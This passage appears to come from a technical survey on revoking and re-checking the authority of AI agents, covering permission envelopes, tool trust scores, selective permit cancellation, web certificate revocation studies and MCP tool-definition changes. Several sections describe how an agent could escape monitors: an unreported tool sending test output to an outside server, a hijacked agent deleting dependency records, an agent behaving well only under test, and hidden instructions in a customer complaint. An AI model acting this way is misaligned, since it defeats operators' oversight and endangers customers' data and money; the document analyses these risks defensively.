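| The envelope does not permit the change | The system suspends the grant | The system suspends the grant |

This model differs most from ordinary access control in the lower left cell. Suppose the operator moves the refund agent to another company's language model. The agent can still reach the same orders and pay the same refunds, so it passes a check on its permissions. But the manager approved an agent that ran on a different model, and if her grant did not allow for such a switch, the system suspends it. Under Shajari's model, the agent would keep running if the policy did not require evidence about the language model.

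A grant may also become unsuitable when no component has changed. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that finishes testing its work and moves on to publishing it. Its model and its list of tools are identical, but its next action affects other people and may be hard to undo. A system that watches only for new tools would miss this. They suggest monitoring six areas:

- the agent's model, instructions and memory
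- its tools and credentials
- any helper agents
- the phase of the task
- outside content that the agent has stored and may later follow
- the enforcement system itself

The envelope has to describe kinds of change because simpler rules work badly. A grant tied to an exact fingerprint of the agent's state would end whenever the agent saved a note to memory, while one tied to the tool list would continue even if a tool's owner replaced its code and kept its name.

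Below the ceiling, the system may reduce the agent's authority at any time, but needs evidence for any other change. Zhang and Zhang then prove that no change to the agent can take its actions past the ceiling. For a single action, the proof is a chain:

actual effects ⊆ effects checked by the monitor ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling

where ⊆ means that everything in one set is also in the next. The proof assumes that every protected action passes through a monitor that the agent cannot alter, and that helpers never receive more authority than the agent that created them. The hardest condition to meet in practice is the first link. The monitor has to know everything that an action might do, but if the new courier tool also sends each customer's address to an advertiser, a request that looks like a parcel lookup has an effect that the monitor never checked.

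The ceiling also limits each effect separately, so an agent with permission to read a confidential file and permission to send messages could leak the file without exceeding either permission. Zhang and Zhang report no experiments, so it is not yet known how often a practical envelope would suspend an agent for a harmless change.

### Scoring a tool's trustworthiness

Both models treat a change as something that either matters or does not, but a tool can also get worse gradually. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, by Sharma, Uttam and Kumar of Ericsson (2026), addresses this in mobile phone networks, where one company's agent often uses another company's tool. If the tool's owner notices a fault and restricts the tool internally, the other company's agent has no standard way to find out. The paper proposes giving each tool a published trust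 status based on a score from 0 to 100.

A tool starts at 100 and loses points for several kinds of bad behaviour, such as recommending settings far from the approved ones, accessing equipment outside its declared scope or making the network perform worse. In their example, a tool that adjusts antennas receives a faulty update. Its recommendations drift, which costs 18 points, and network performance drops, which costs another 10. A further anomaly costs 3 and takes the score to 69. The default thresholds then work as follows:

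| Status | Score must fall below | Minimum wait first | What the tool may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | – | – | Everything |
| Monitored | 70 | None | Everything, under closer observation |
| Restricted | 50 | 24 hours as monitored | Read only |
| Revoked | 20 | 4 hours as restricted | Nothing |

A tool's status can drop only one level at a time. The waits prevent a brief fault during maintenance from disabling a tool that other systems need, and they give operators time to investigate. Sharma and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative and expect operators to adjust them.

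These waits are far too long for a tool that an attacker has taken over. If its score falls from 100 to 0 at noon on Monday, the tool becomes monitored at once but can still change the network until noon on Tuesday and read data until 4 p.m. that day. Operators can skip the waits by changing the policy, which makes the system immediately reassess every tool the policy covers, but somebody has to realise that this is necessary. Oddly, a critical violation leads to immediate revocation for a new tool still in its learning period but not for a trusted one. A safer design would use the score for gradual decline and suspend a tool at once when there is good evidence of compromise.

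When a tool loses points, the tools that depend on it lose points too. The penalty halves at each step and stops after three steps, so a loss of 18 points takes 9 points from a direct dependent, 4.5 from the next tool and 2.25 from the one after that. This keeps one fault from disabling a whole network. But false data may do as much harm after passing through several tools. If the courier tool wrongly reports a parcel as lost and a second tool copies that report into a summary, a refund based on the summary is as mistaken as one based on the original report.

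Unlike deriving new authority, the scheme also reviews what the tool has already done. When a tool's status falls, the system searches the log for every change the tool made over the past 72 hours and traces which services those changes affected. In the antenna example, it finds 847 changes to 12 cells, affecting three network services, so the operator can undo the most important changes first. A shop could use a similar search to list every refund that has relied on the courier tool since the tool's last update.

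### Cancelling every approval or only some

Shajari's prototype keeps one epoch for all of an agent's authority. When the courier tool changes and the agent loses the power to pay refunds, the new epoch also cancels the agent's queued order lookups, which had nothing to do with couriers. *SCOPE-DT* (Roy, 2026) gives each dependency its own epoch. A permit for an action records the epochs of only those dependencies that supported it and stays valid until one of them changes.

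Roy designed the system for digital twins, which are working models of factories, payment systems and the like that agents use to plan and carry out actions. An action may need all the dependencies in a group, any one of them, or a minimum number. For example, a refund might need the order record and a report from either of two courier services. If the agent's permit is based on the first courier's report, a change at that courier cancels the permit, but a change at the second doesn't. After a cancellation, the agent can apply for a new permit based on the second courier's report.

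In a simulation, Roy compared this design with a global reset, which cancels every permit whenever a single shared epoch advances.

| What changed | Error measured | Global reset | SCOPE-DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated dependency | Valid permits rejected | 100% | 0.34% |
| A dependency the permit relied on | Invalid permits accepted | 0% | 0.45% |
| The policy | Invalid permits accepted | 0% | 0.34% |
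| The recorded state of the system | Invalid permits accepted | 0% | 0.58% |

Accepting an invalid permit can do more harm than rejecting a valid one, because a rejected agent can usually apply for another permit, but a refund paid on an invalid permit may be impossible to recover. If 10,000 permits became invalid at once, an error rate of 0.45% would leave 45 of them usable. An operator might reasonably use selective cancellation for order lookups and a full reset for refunds.

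None of these percentages predicts how a real system would perform. The global reset rejects all valid permits after an unrelated change by design. Comparing a permit's epochs with the current ones is exact, so SCOPE-DT should make no errors if its records are right. Roy added errors by reversing decisions at random, with a probability equal to 5.5% of an assumed error rate in the dependency records. Mistakes in real records would cluster. If somebody forgot to record that refunds depend on the courier tool, every refund permit would survive every change to that tool.

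A broader set of simulations, with 288 runs covering manufacturing, banking and insurance, included a stronger comparison method, full re-evaluation. This method rechecks every action after each incident, without working out which ones the incident affects.

| Method | Unsafe actions carried out, as a share of all proposals | Safe, unaffected actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping everything | 0% | 0% |
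| Full re-evaluation | 0.67–0.97% | 97.17–97.48% |
| SCOPE-DT | 0.66–0.94% | 96.35–96.69% |

Full re-evaluation was about as safe and completed slightly more of the unaffected work, but it needs more computing. For a graph of 100,000 items, Roy estimates that full re-evaluation takes 154 to 174 milliseconds and SCOPE-DT takes 0.8 to 3.2. These estimates come from a formula with preset values rather than timed runs. Even the longer time would hardly matter to an organization whose tools change a few times a day. It could recheck everything after each change and still cancel only the permits that fail.

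### Changes that nobody reports or records

All of these designs depend on a person or system detecting the change. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which the monitor works correctly and still fails. A coding agent has permission to read a repository, edit its source code and run tests. The software around the agent then reloads its settings and adds a tool with network access, without notifying the monitor. The agent runs a permitted test whose output now goes to an outside server. The monitor still has the old list of tools, so it finds no network access in the request and approves it. The agent can repeat this any number of times.

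An epoch offers no protection here because it advances only after the system learns of the change. As with a stolen token, most of the exposure window is likely to pass before anybody notices. Remote tools are especially hard to monitor, since their owners can replace the code without changing anything customers can see. Signed components and formal statements from providers may help, but Zhang and Zhang do not consider any existing method a general solution.

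A system can also detect a change but fail to connect it to the right permissions. In Shajari's dashboard test, the system ignored a new colour theme because no recorded permission depended on it. It would also have ignored a new courier tool if nobody had recorded that refunds depend on couriers. The prototype cannot find dependencies that nobody has recorded. Combinations of changes are even harder to handle, because two changes that the grant allows separately, such as adding a software package and editing a settings file, may together open a connection to the internet.

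Like Khan and Syed's rules, Roy's design withholds an action when it cannot determine the current state of a dependency. This covers a listed dependency that the system cannot reach, but not a dependency that nobody listed. For the most harmful actions, an operator could reverse the default so that, for example, a change to any component suspends refunds unless somebody has recorded that the component is irrelevant.

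Even with good records, the evidence itself can be misleading, because an agent that can tell a test from real work may behave well only during the test. The result would be authentic, up to date and about the right version of the agent, but a poor guide to what the agent does with customers' money. Shajari suggests adding a third condition, that the evidence be representative of real use, but leaves open how to verify this.

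### False alarms and the return of authority

If a system reduces an agent's authority whenever something looks wrong, an attacker who cannot gain the agent's permissions may still be able to get them removed, for example by planting false reports during the busiest week of the year that the courier tool is faulty. Shajari calls this an authority-denial attack. If a single epoch covers everything, each false alarm also cancels all of the agent's queued work.

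Shajari proposes matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A failed cryptographic check on a tool is strong evidence of tampering and justifies immediate action. A single odd result is weaker evidence, so the policy might require a second source before removing any permissions, or lower the refund limit instead of ending refunds. Selective permits also help, because a false alarm about couriers then does not affect order lookups. None of the evaluations tested how well these measures work against someone who deliberately triggers alarms.

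The designs also differ on who may restore authority. In Shajari's market scenario, the system restored the agent's limits automatically once conditions returned to those the evidence covered. In Sharma and colleagues' design, a monitored tool can become trusted again after 14 days without an anomaly if its score is at least 80. A restricted or revoked tool also needs an operator's approval. The observation period for a returning tool starts at one week and doubles with each further revocation, up to eight weeks.

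Automatic restoration makes sense where the original condition is easy to check and hard to fake, such as the state of a large market. It is riskier after an attack, because an attacker who controls the courier tool can make it report the old version number. A system that relies on that number would then restore the agent's power to issue refunds while the agent is still receiving false data.

Repairing the tool may not be enough either, because an agent that regains its authority while the outcome of a refund is still unknown may pay it twice. Retries carry the same risk under a use limit. Roy therefore attaches a list of obligations to each incident. The operator might have to renew the evidence, reverse a step that went wrong or find out what happened to an uncertain payment. The agent regains its normal authority only when every item has been verified. The repair work uses separate, narrower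 permissions, so an agent can look into a payment without being able to make new ones.

In simulation, SCOPE-DT restored authority too early in 0.93% of cases, compared with 5.22% for full re-evaluation. Roy based the recovery times on assumptions about each method, so the size of the difference is not reliable. Whatever the size of the difference, checking the current rules again does not reveal whether an earlier payment arrived.

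### Why the agent should not decide

The agent is often the best-informed party. After a few hundred lookups, it may have a good idea of whether the new courier tool works, and it knows what its next step requires. Letting the agent report no problems and ask for its authority back would be convenient.

Zhang and Zhang show how this would weaken security. Suppose the shop raises the agent's limit from $20 to $200 per refund after 100 refunds without a complaint. An attacker who controls the agent can have it issue 100 small, legitimate refunds and then use the higher limit. Against that attacker, the limit was effectively $200 from the start. The rule may still be useful, because it keeps an honest but unreliable agent from issuing large refunds until it has a record of handling small ones.

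A limit below the ceiling protects against an attacker only if raising it requires something the agent cannot produce, such as an independent test or a person's signature. A waiting period can also work, since the agent cannot shorten it. Zhang and Zhang add that authority tends to build up, because evidence accumulates and nothing forces the system to reduce permissions that earlier evidence justified. They suggest withdrawing permissions the agent has not used for a while. This reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes but does not lower the limit an attacker can reach, because the agent can earn the permissions back the same way.

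An agent's report of what it needs is no more reliable than its report of its own performance. If a customer's complaint contains hidden instructions to collect bank details, the agent may sincerely plan a task that requires access to them. Shajari therefore lets an agent request more authority and accepts independent logs of its past work as evidence, but does not let the agent decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

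The agent must also be unable to change the policy, the dependency graph, the epoch or the enforcement point. Shajari assumes this protection and does not test whether it can be broken. A company could undermine it through carelessness, for instance by giving the agent administrator rights over the cloud account that stores the dependency graph. A hijacked agent could then delete the link between refunds and the courier tool, and later changes to the tool would no longer trigger a review of the agent's refund authority.

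## Measurements of certificate revocation and leaked keys

Most of the results so far come from calculations or from designers testing their own software. Web certificates have a much longer record. They have had both expiry and revocation from the start, and researchers can study them from outside because a website sends its certificate to anyone who connects.

A web certificate links a key to a domain, such as a shop's web address, and the browser verifies it. A thief who copies the shop's private key can pose as the shop until the certificate expires or the browser detects that the issuer has revoked it. The thief also needs a way to intercept visitors' traffic, for example by controlling a wireless network.

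### How browsers checked for revocation

Browsers had two main ways to learn that a certificate had been revoked. They could download the issuer's revocation list, or ask the issuer about one certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). A revocation list works much like a status list for tokens, and OCSP works much like token introspection.

*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) measured the drawbacks of both ways of checking whether a certificate has been revoked. With revocation lists, a browser had to download 51 kilobytes to check a typical certificate, and the largest list was 76 megabytes. An OCSP response was usually under one kilobyte, but the browser had to wait for it before loading the page, and the request revealed to the issuer which site the person was visiting. A website could avoid the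 delay by fetching the response itself and sending it with its certificate, but only about 3% of certificates came from servers that did so.

Browser makers also had to decide what to do when a request for a certificate's status went unanswered. If browsers refused the certificate, an outage at one issuer could make thousands of sites unreachable. Most browsers therefore accepted it, a policy known as soft-fail. But an attacker who can intercept a visitor's traffic can usually block the status request too, so soft-fail gives little protection against the people most likely to use a stolen key.

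Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. They created their own certificate issuer, made each browser trust it, and set up 244 test cases, including revoked certificates and status servers that did not respond. No mobile browser checked for revocation. When the revocation status of a site's own certificate was unavailable, every desktop browser accepted the certificate except recent versions of Internet Explorer. Chrome relied mostly on a short list of revocations that Google selected and sent to browsers. The list contained 0.35% of the revocations the researchers found.

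By then, browsers seldom checked whether certificates had been revoked, so website owners saw little reason to revoke them. Because revocations were rare, browser makers saw little reason to check more often.

### Heartbleed and the time people take to decide

Outsiders usually cannot tell when an owner should have revoked a certificate, because they do not know when its key was stolen. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, was an exception because every affected owner had the same reason to act on the day it became public, 7 April 2014. The flaw let anyone read parts of a server's memory, including its private key, without leaving a trace in OpenSSL's logs. It affected up to 17% of secure web servers at the time of disclosure and received heavy press coverage.

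Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues used Heartbleed as a natural experiment in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*. In the earlier exposure formula, the announcement removed most of the time needed to notice a problem but left the time needed to decide and act. They combined roughly weekly scans of the internet with a list of the million most popular sites, and used each server's features to work out whether it had ever run a vulnerable version.

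The study found 107,712 certificates whose keys an attacker could have copied. After three weeks, owners had replaced 27% of these certificates and revoked 13%. After sixteen weeks, the figures had risen only to 30% and 14%. About 90% of the affected sites had repaired their software within the first three weeks, so most owners fixed the flaw but kept using keys that might have been stolen.

Zhang and colleagues found that issuers had updated more than 95% of their revocation lists within the previous 24 hours, so the lists were not the main cause of delay. Revocations fell every weekend, which suggests that they had to wait for people to act. Even owners who replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed did not revoke the old one in 60% of cases. About 4% of the replacements reused the old key, so they gave no protection against a thief who had copied it.

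Some of these owners may have judged the risk correctly. Nobody knows how many keys attackers took, and a few administrators told the researchers that their servers held nothing sensitive. Others said they had patched quickly, but the flaw had existed for two years before anyone announced it.

Issuers miss revocation deadlines too. In March 2020 Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke over 3 million certificates because of a fault in its checks, but it revoked 1.7 million. Microsoft PKI Services reports in *Failure to Revoke in 5 Days for 1962829* that it missed a five-day deadline after a copying error in a policy document put its certificates in breach of that policy. Replacing a working certificate can take a website offline, so owners and issuers are reluctant to revoke one over a technicality.

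Revocation is also more common than its poor record might suggest. The share of unexpired certificates that had been revoked rose from a little over 1% before Heartbleed to over 8% by early 2015, mostly because of Heartbleed. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites a rate of 1.29% for periods without a mass revocation. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) counted over 900 million valid certificates and over 8 million revoked ones in November 2024, again about 1%.

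### Certificates that outlast the facts

A certificate can also become inaccurate without anyone stealing its key. In *Stale TLS Certificates*, Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023) looked for cases where someone other than a domain's current operator held a working key for it. They compared 5 billion certificates from public logs with revocation lists, domain registrations and daily scans of internet addresses. They counted three kinds of case and estimated how much the total days of exposure would have fallen if certificates had had shorter lifetimes.

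| What happened | Domains newly affected per day | Median exposure | Reduction with a 90-day limit | Reduction with a 45-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else obtained the private key | 347 | 398 days | 75.2% | 89.6% |
| The domain changed owner | 1,214 | 90 days | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| The site left Cloudflare, which had managed its certificate | 7,722 | 300 days | 75.3% | 97.7% |

The daily counts are minimums and come from different periods. The third row, for example, covers only the largest hosting company of its kind. Even so, cases in which nobody stole a key were far more common than compromised keys. A hosting company that keeps a former customer's key is much like an agent that keeps its access after its task ends. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) points out that if an attacker misused such a key, the browser would show its usual padlock and the visitor would have no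 reason to be suspicious.

A shorter lifetime can make a certificate expire before its domain changes hands or its key is compromised, and if it doesn't, it still shortens the exposure. More than half of the ownership changes came over 90 days after the certificate was issued, so under a 90-day limit many of those certificates would have expired first. Only 1% of key compromises came that late, so almost none of those certificates would have expired first, but the exposure would have ended much sooner. The 1% figure may not be typical, because over 65% of the key-compromise revocations followed a single breach at the hosting company GoDaddy in late 2021.

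Ma and colleagues calculated these reductions by moving the expiry dates of past certificates earlier and counting the days that remained. The calculation assumes that nobody would have renewed the certificates after the earlier expiry. They warn that automatic renewal can break this assumption, for instance when a host's software keeps requesting certificates for a customer who is about to leave. An issuer that renews an agent's tokens without checking the grant has the same weakness. The study also dates each compromise from its revocation, which leaves out the time the thief had the key before anyone noticed.

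None of these figures measures actual abuse. In a random sample of 100,000 domains that had changed owner, about 1% had links to malware or phishing while the previous owner still held a working certificate. The data do not show whether anyone used those certificates to impersonate the new owner.

### The move to shorter lifetimes

The CA/Browser Forum, in which issuers and browser makers agree on rules for certificates, voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers voted in favour, none against, and five abstained; Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour (*Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). According to DigiCert, one of the issuers, the maximum falls to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

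The ballot also shortens how long an issuer may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain, from 398 days to 10. Under the old rules, an issuer could use a 398-day-old check to issue a certificate that lasted another 398 days, so somebody who lost the domain just after the check could still hold a valid certificate for it more than two years later. The new limits reduce that worst case to 57 days. For agents, the equivalent is the time since somebody last confirmed the grant, which can be much longer than the lifetime of any one token.

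Since January 2026, all Let's Encrypt customers have been able to request certificates that last 160 hours, or just over six days. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, argues that these greatly reduce the damage from a stolen key because revocation is unreliable. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, however, because not every customer has automated renewal. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026, the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days, and it will lower its maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

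A short-lived certificate limits exposure only if the browser rechecks it. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) reports that after a first full connection, a browser can resume its session with the server for up to seven days without examining the certificate, and each new connection can extend that period. Browsers at the time did not check whether the certificate had since expired, so a malicious server could keep a returning visitor's session alive well after a six-day certificate expired. Similarly, a verifier that checks an agent's token only when a connection opens could keep accepting the token after it expires.

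### Pushed revocation

In August 2025 Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since each request linked a visitor's network address to a website. The service was also expensive to run. At its peak it received about 340 billion requests a month, or more than 140,000 a second. A partner company's caches handled all but 15,000 of the requests each second. In the earlier example of agents that each make two calls a second, 70,000 agents would produce 140,000 requests a second if verifiers checked every call with the issuer.

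Other issuers are also moving to shut down OCSP, though Google Trust Services delayed doing so until May 2026 after customers asked for more time, according to its *OCSP Support Update* (2025).

Let's Encrypt still revokes certificates and publishes the revocations in lists. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes how Firefox now delivers the contents of such lists to its users in a compact form. Mozilla gathers revocations from all the issuers it trusts and compresses them into a file that Firefox can use to check whether a certificate has been revoked. Firefox downloads updates every 12 hours and checks each certificate on the user's machine, so the lookup doesn't reveal to any outside party which sites the user visits. An attacker who blocks a single connection can't hide a revocation that Firefox has already stored.

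Compression made this practical. The original lists total about 300 megabytes, while a Firefox user downloads an average of 300 kilobytes a day. The lookups are also faster than asking the issuer, which typically delayed a connection by 100 milliseconds. In 2025, Chrome's list was twice the size of Firefox's daily download and covered about 1% of revocations, roughly 35,000 out of 4 million. Google selects the revocations it considers most important, but Mozilla argues that nobody can select them reliably, because about half of all revocations come without a stated reason. Mozilla has since worked on bringing the feature from desktop to Firefox for Android.

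Suppose a thief copies a website's key one day after the issuer creates the certificate, and the owner revokes the certificate two days later. The thief can then go on deceiving visitors for roughly these periods:

| Visitor's software | 90-day certificate | Six-day certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox with pushed revocations | About half a day, plus the time Mozilla takes to collect the revocation | The same |
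| Software that never learns of the revocation | 87 days | 3 days 16 hours |

Revocation is much faster than waiting for expiry when it works, and a short lifetime limits the damage if revocation fails. If the owner never noticed the theft, only the six-day certificate would help. The CA/Browser Forum accordingly calls revocation a "complementary" measure, even though its ballot criticises the existing status services at length. Shorter lifetimes also keep revocation lists smaller, because a revoked certificate has to stay on the list only until it would have expired. Mozilla supported shorter lifetimes partly for this reason.

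Browser makers and issuers have largely abandoned asking the issuer during each visit whether a certificate has been revoked and accepting the certificate if no answer comes. Expiry alone did not replace this practice.

### Programs other than browsers

Agents seldom benefit from these improvements, because most of them reach their tools through ordinary software libraries rather than Firefox. Ma and colleagues note that common tools and libraries for calling online services don't check for revocation by default. Ochtman writes in *Upki* that Windows and macOS provide system services for these checks, but that non-browser programs on Linux don't make them. Many agents and the servers they call run on Linux.

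If somebody steals the private key of the order system's MCP server and can redirect the agent's traffic, they can impersonate the server. An agent on Linux would probably accept the server's certificate even if the owner had revoked it within an hour of the theft, and would send the thief its access token. Even if the agent's own credentials were short-lived and well managed, the thief would receive each new one until the server's certificate expired.

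Canonical, the company behind the Linux system Ubuntu, is funding upki, a project that aims to close this gap using Mozilla's revocation data. *upki preview for ubuntu* (2026) announced an experimental version in July 2026 that works with OpenSSL, the library that had the Heartbleed bug. Until such checks are standard, MCP server operators have a particularly good reason to choose six-day certificates.

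### Keys that have no expiry date

A private key does not expire when its certificate does. If the owner renews a certificate and keeps the old key, a thief who has that key can use the new certificate too. Key reuse is common. Before Heartbleed, up to 53% of replacement certificates kept the same key. Ayrey and Leon, writing for the security company Truffle Security, found widely used software frameworks that reuse keys by design.

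Ferry, Valadon and colleagues (2026), in *Private key leaks*, investigated how many leaked keys still protect real websites. They computed a fingerprint of each leaked key and searched for it in the public certificate logs, then tested whether the matching certificates were valid and whether sites were still using them. daily.dev's *2,622 valid certificates exposed* summarises the results and describes the work as a joint study by the security company GitGuardian and Google. The researchers began with about a million private keys exposed since 2021 on GitHub and Docker Hub, which are sites for sharing code and software packages. More than 40,000 of the keys matched a total of 140,000 certificates.

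In September 2025, 2,622 of those certificates, under 2% of the matches, were still valid. More than 900 of them belonged to large companies, healthcare providers and government agencies. Since owners rarely revoked certificates, expiry must account for most of the rest. This is probably the clearest evidence for expiry, because it worked for owners who did not know their keys had leaked. But expiry also depends on owners changing their keys, and an average of three or more certificates per matched key suggests that many did not.

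The researchers then tried to have the remaining certificates revoked. They sent 4,300 emails to about 600 organisations, and only 9% responded. They then contacted the issuers, after which 97% of the cases were resolved. In January 2026, 84 certificates were still valid. The comparison is not controlled, because the researchers contacted the issuers second and industry rules oblige issuers to revoke certificates whose keys are compromised. Still, it suggests that whoever finds a leaked credential should be able to report it to the party that can cancel it, without waiting for its owner.

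Certificate logs record when issuers create certificates but not when anyone uses them, so measurements based on these logs can't show how soon thieves find a leaked key or what they do with it.

An agent's API key is more like a private key than a certificate, because it usually works until somebody cancels it. If a flaw exposed the API keys of 1,000 agents, and their operators reacted as website owners did to Heartbleed, they would have cancelled about 140 keys after sixteen weeks. The other 860 would still work and would have no end date. The certificates that website owners replaced but did not revoke after Heartbleed did have end dates, and 60% of them expired within a year, although 10% were valid for more than three years.

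An API key is also easier to abuse than a website's private key, because a thief can normally use it from any computer without having to intercept somebody's traffic. The figures for certificates may therefore understate the danger of a leaked API key, even if both stay valid for the same length of time.

Measurements of MCP servers are less complete. Zhou and colleagues found many servers operating without authentication. An agent presents no credential to these servers, so neither expiry nor revocation can end its access. The operator has to shut the server down, block the agent's network access or add authentication first. Scans of this kind can also show which servers advertise OAuth, but not the age of a key that an operator has pasted into an agent's settings. They therefore don't measure how many agents depend on keys that nobody has changed for years.

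### How far the findings apply to agents

The evidence on human delay applies best to agents' credentials. After Heartbleed, website owners had a public warning, a clear instruction and a known procedure, but most still did not revoke their certificates. Deciding to revoke an agent's credential may be harder, because the operator often has to judge whether the agent misbehaved and which other systems will stop working. Some operators can automate the decision, which most website owners could not do in 2014, but only for problems that a monitor can recognise.

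The findings on distribution apply less well to agents' credentials. A certificate proves a website's identity to millions of browsers, and the website's owner cannot make any of them check for revocation. An agent's token carries permissions and may pass through only a few gateways, all run by the company that uses the agent. That company can tell every gateway about a revocation within seconds. In the tests that Insinuator reports, Microsoft's much larger system usually did this within minutes. The company loses this advantage when its agents work across many other companies' services because, like a website owner, it cannot make those services check for revocation.

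Gateways also make it easier to avoid soft-fail. A browser that refuses a certificate blocks a site the user wants to visit, and the user may switch to another browser. A company can set its own gateway to refuse refunds whenever the revocation service is unavailable, and its agents cannot switch to another gateway.

The numbers on lifetimes are the least applicable to agents. A six-day certificate lasts 160 times as long as a one-hour access token, and an agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. Ma and colleagues' estimate of a 75% reduction depends on when domains changed owners and when keys leaked during the lives of year-long certificates. To make a similar estimate for agents, an operator would need to record when each task ended or each credential leaked, and how long the credential kept working afterwards.

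## Measurements of approvals that survive tool updates

In the models for re-evaluating authority, a monitor reports that a tool has changed and the system then works out what the agent may still do. Most deployed agent software has no such monitor. When a publisher updates a tool that a user has approved, the approval usually carries over to the new version.

An MCP server sends the agent a definition of each tool. The definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool accepts and the values each may take. A rewritten description can change when and how the model uses the tool, and a wider schema lets the agent use more arguments or values. The tool's code is separate from the definition, and new code can do something different even when the agent makes the same call.

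### How often tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) examined 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers. Between the first and latest versions, publishers modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. In servers published through npm, the main package site for JavaScript, the most common changes were edited descriptions and new tools. An edit can mislead an agent even when it isn't malicious. In one test, a slightly reworded description of a page-fetching tool led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to add invalid options to a web address. The fetch failed, and the agent published a page of papers from 2023 instead of the latest ones.

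The official MCP registry, where clients look up servers, does not record changes to tool definitions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found no tool definitions in any of the 72,606 version records the registry held in August 2026. For each server, the registry stores a short description, the packages and the address. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 36.4% had changed their description, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

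Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that only 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. This is compatible with Kraishan's result, because Kraishan counted any change over as much as eleven months and left out servers with a single version. Bharti also tested whether a security team could keep up by re-checking the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past. This would have found only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti recommends re-checking a server whenever there is a change in the hash of its description, a short fingerprint computed from the text that changes if the text does.

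### An update that let the agent choose the shell

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, compared tool definitions across successive releases of 39 public MCP servers. They installed 604 releases published between January 2025 and September 2026 and requested the list of tools from each. They found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema had changed. In 580 of these the change was backward compatible, meaning that every call that had worked before still worked. Of those 580 changes, 412 let the agent specify something it could not specify before, even though developers generally regard backward-compatible changes as safe.

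Desktop Commander, a server through which an agent can run commands on the user's computer, made one of these changes. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added an argument for the shell, the program that interprets the command, and accepted any text as its value.

Suppose a user had approved the old version with a rule that allowed only commands known to be harmless in one particular shell. After the update, the agent could also choose which shell interpreted those commands. The same text can do something different in another shell, so the rule no longer determined what would run. A compatibility test would not have detected the problem, because the old calls still worked.

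Many of the 412 changes matter much less, because even an argument that sets the number of results per page counts as a widening. To find the important ones, two of the three researchers separately labelled arguments by whether their value could change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account it uses or how the action runs, and the third settled disagreements. At least 76 of the changes added or widened an argument that could affect one of these. One let the agent choose a web address to receive notifications, and another let it choose the target project on GitLab, a site for sharing code.

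### When to keep an approval and when to suspend it

Ameur and colleagues propose keeping an approval only if the update gives the agent no choice that the approved version withheld. Their rule works roughly as follows:

1. If the server's identity has changed, suspend all its tools.
2. If the server has withdrawn a reassuring label from a tool, such as "read-only", suspend that tool.
3. If the input schema is identical, keep the approval.
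4. If the old schema links arguments to one another, for example by requiring either an order number or an email address, treat the answer as unknown and suspend the tool.
5. Otherwise, compare every argument. Suspend the tool if the agent can supply a new argument, or if an existing one accepts new values, has become optional or has a new default.
6. If none of this applies, keep the approval and log the decision.

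A tool's default values matter because the agent may leave an argument out. If a refund tool's default changes from store credit to cash, the same call will refund cash instead.

While a tool is suspended, the client hides it from the model and refuses calls to it. The user can approve the new version, approve it with a tighter limit, or refuse it. Step 5 would suspend Desktop Commander's command tool, and the user could then approve the update on the condition that the agent uses only the original shell.

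The rule sometimes keeps an approval that a compatibility test would flag. For example, if an update makes an optional argument required, some old calls fail, but the update gives the agent no new abilities.

By default, the rule treats every argument as potentially important. An organisation can list the harmless ones itself, but the rule ignores a server's claims that an argument is harmless. Ameur and colleagues also tried guessing from the arguments' names which ones were important. This would have reduced repeat approvals from 645 to 413, but a quarter of the arguments it flagged were harmless, and it missed at least 40% of the important ones.

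A proof shows that a series of updates that each pass the rule cannot add up to a widening, provided every comparison is correct. The comparisons are harder to get right. In a test on 600 artificial schema changes, 330 of which widened something, the version of the rule that the conference reviewed silently accepted 27 widenings. The corrected version accepted none, but it also suspended tools after 123 of the 270 harmless changes.

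### The cost in repeat approvals

The usual alternative is pinning, which ties an approval to the hash of a tool's definition and requires a new approval after any change. Ameur and colleagues counted how often each method would have prompted users about tools they had already approved.

| Method | Repeat approvals | Compatible widenings accepted silently | Asks about new descriptions? |
|---|---|---|---|
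| Compatibility test | 617 | 412 | No |
| Keep-or-suspend rule | 645 | 0 | No |
| Pinning the input schema | 1,197 | 0 | No |
| Pinning the schema and the description | 2,004 | 0 | Yes |

Every method would also ask about the 907 tools that updates added.

The keep-or-suspend rule produces only 28 more questions than the compatibility test, but the two respond to different changes. The compatibility test triggers a question when old calls stop working, and in 333 of those cases the update had only narrowed what the tool accepted. The keep-or-suspend rule catches all 412 compatible widenings. A simpler rule, which triggers a question whenever the new schema accepts a call that the old one rejected, would produce 693 questions. It would still miss seven widenings, because it ignores what happens when the agent leaves an argument out.

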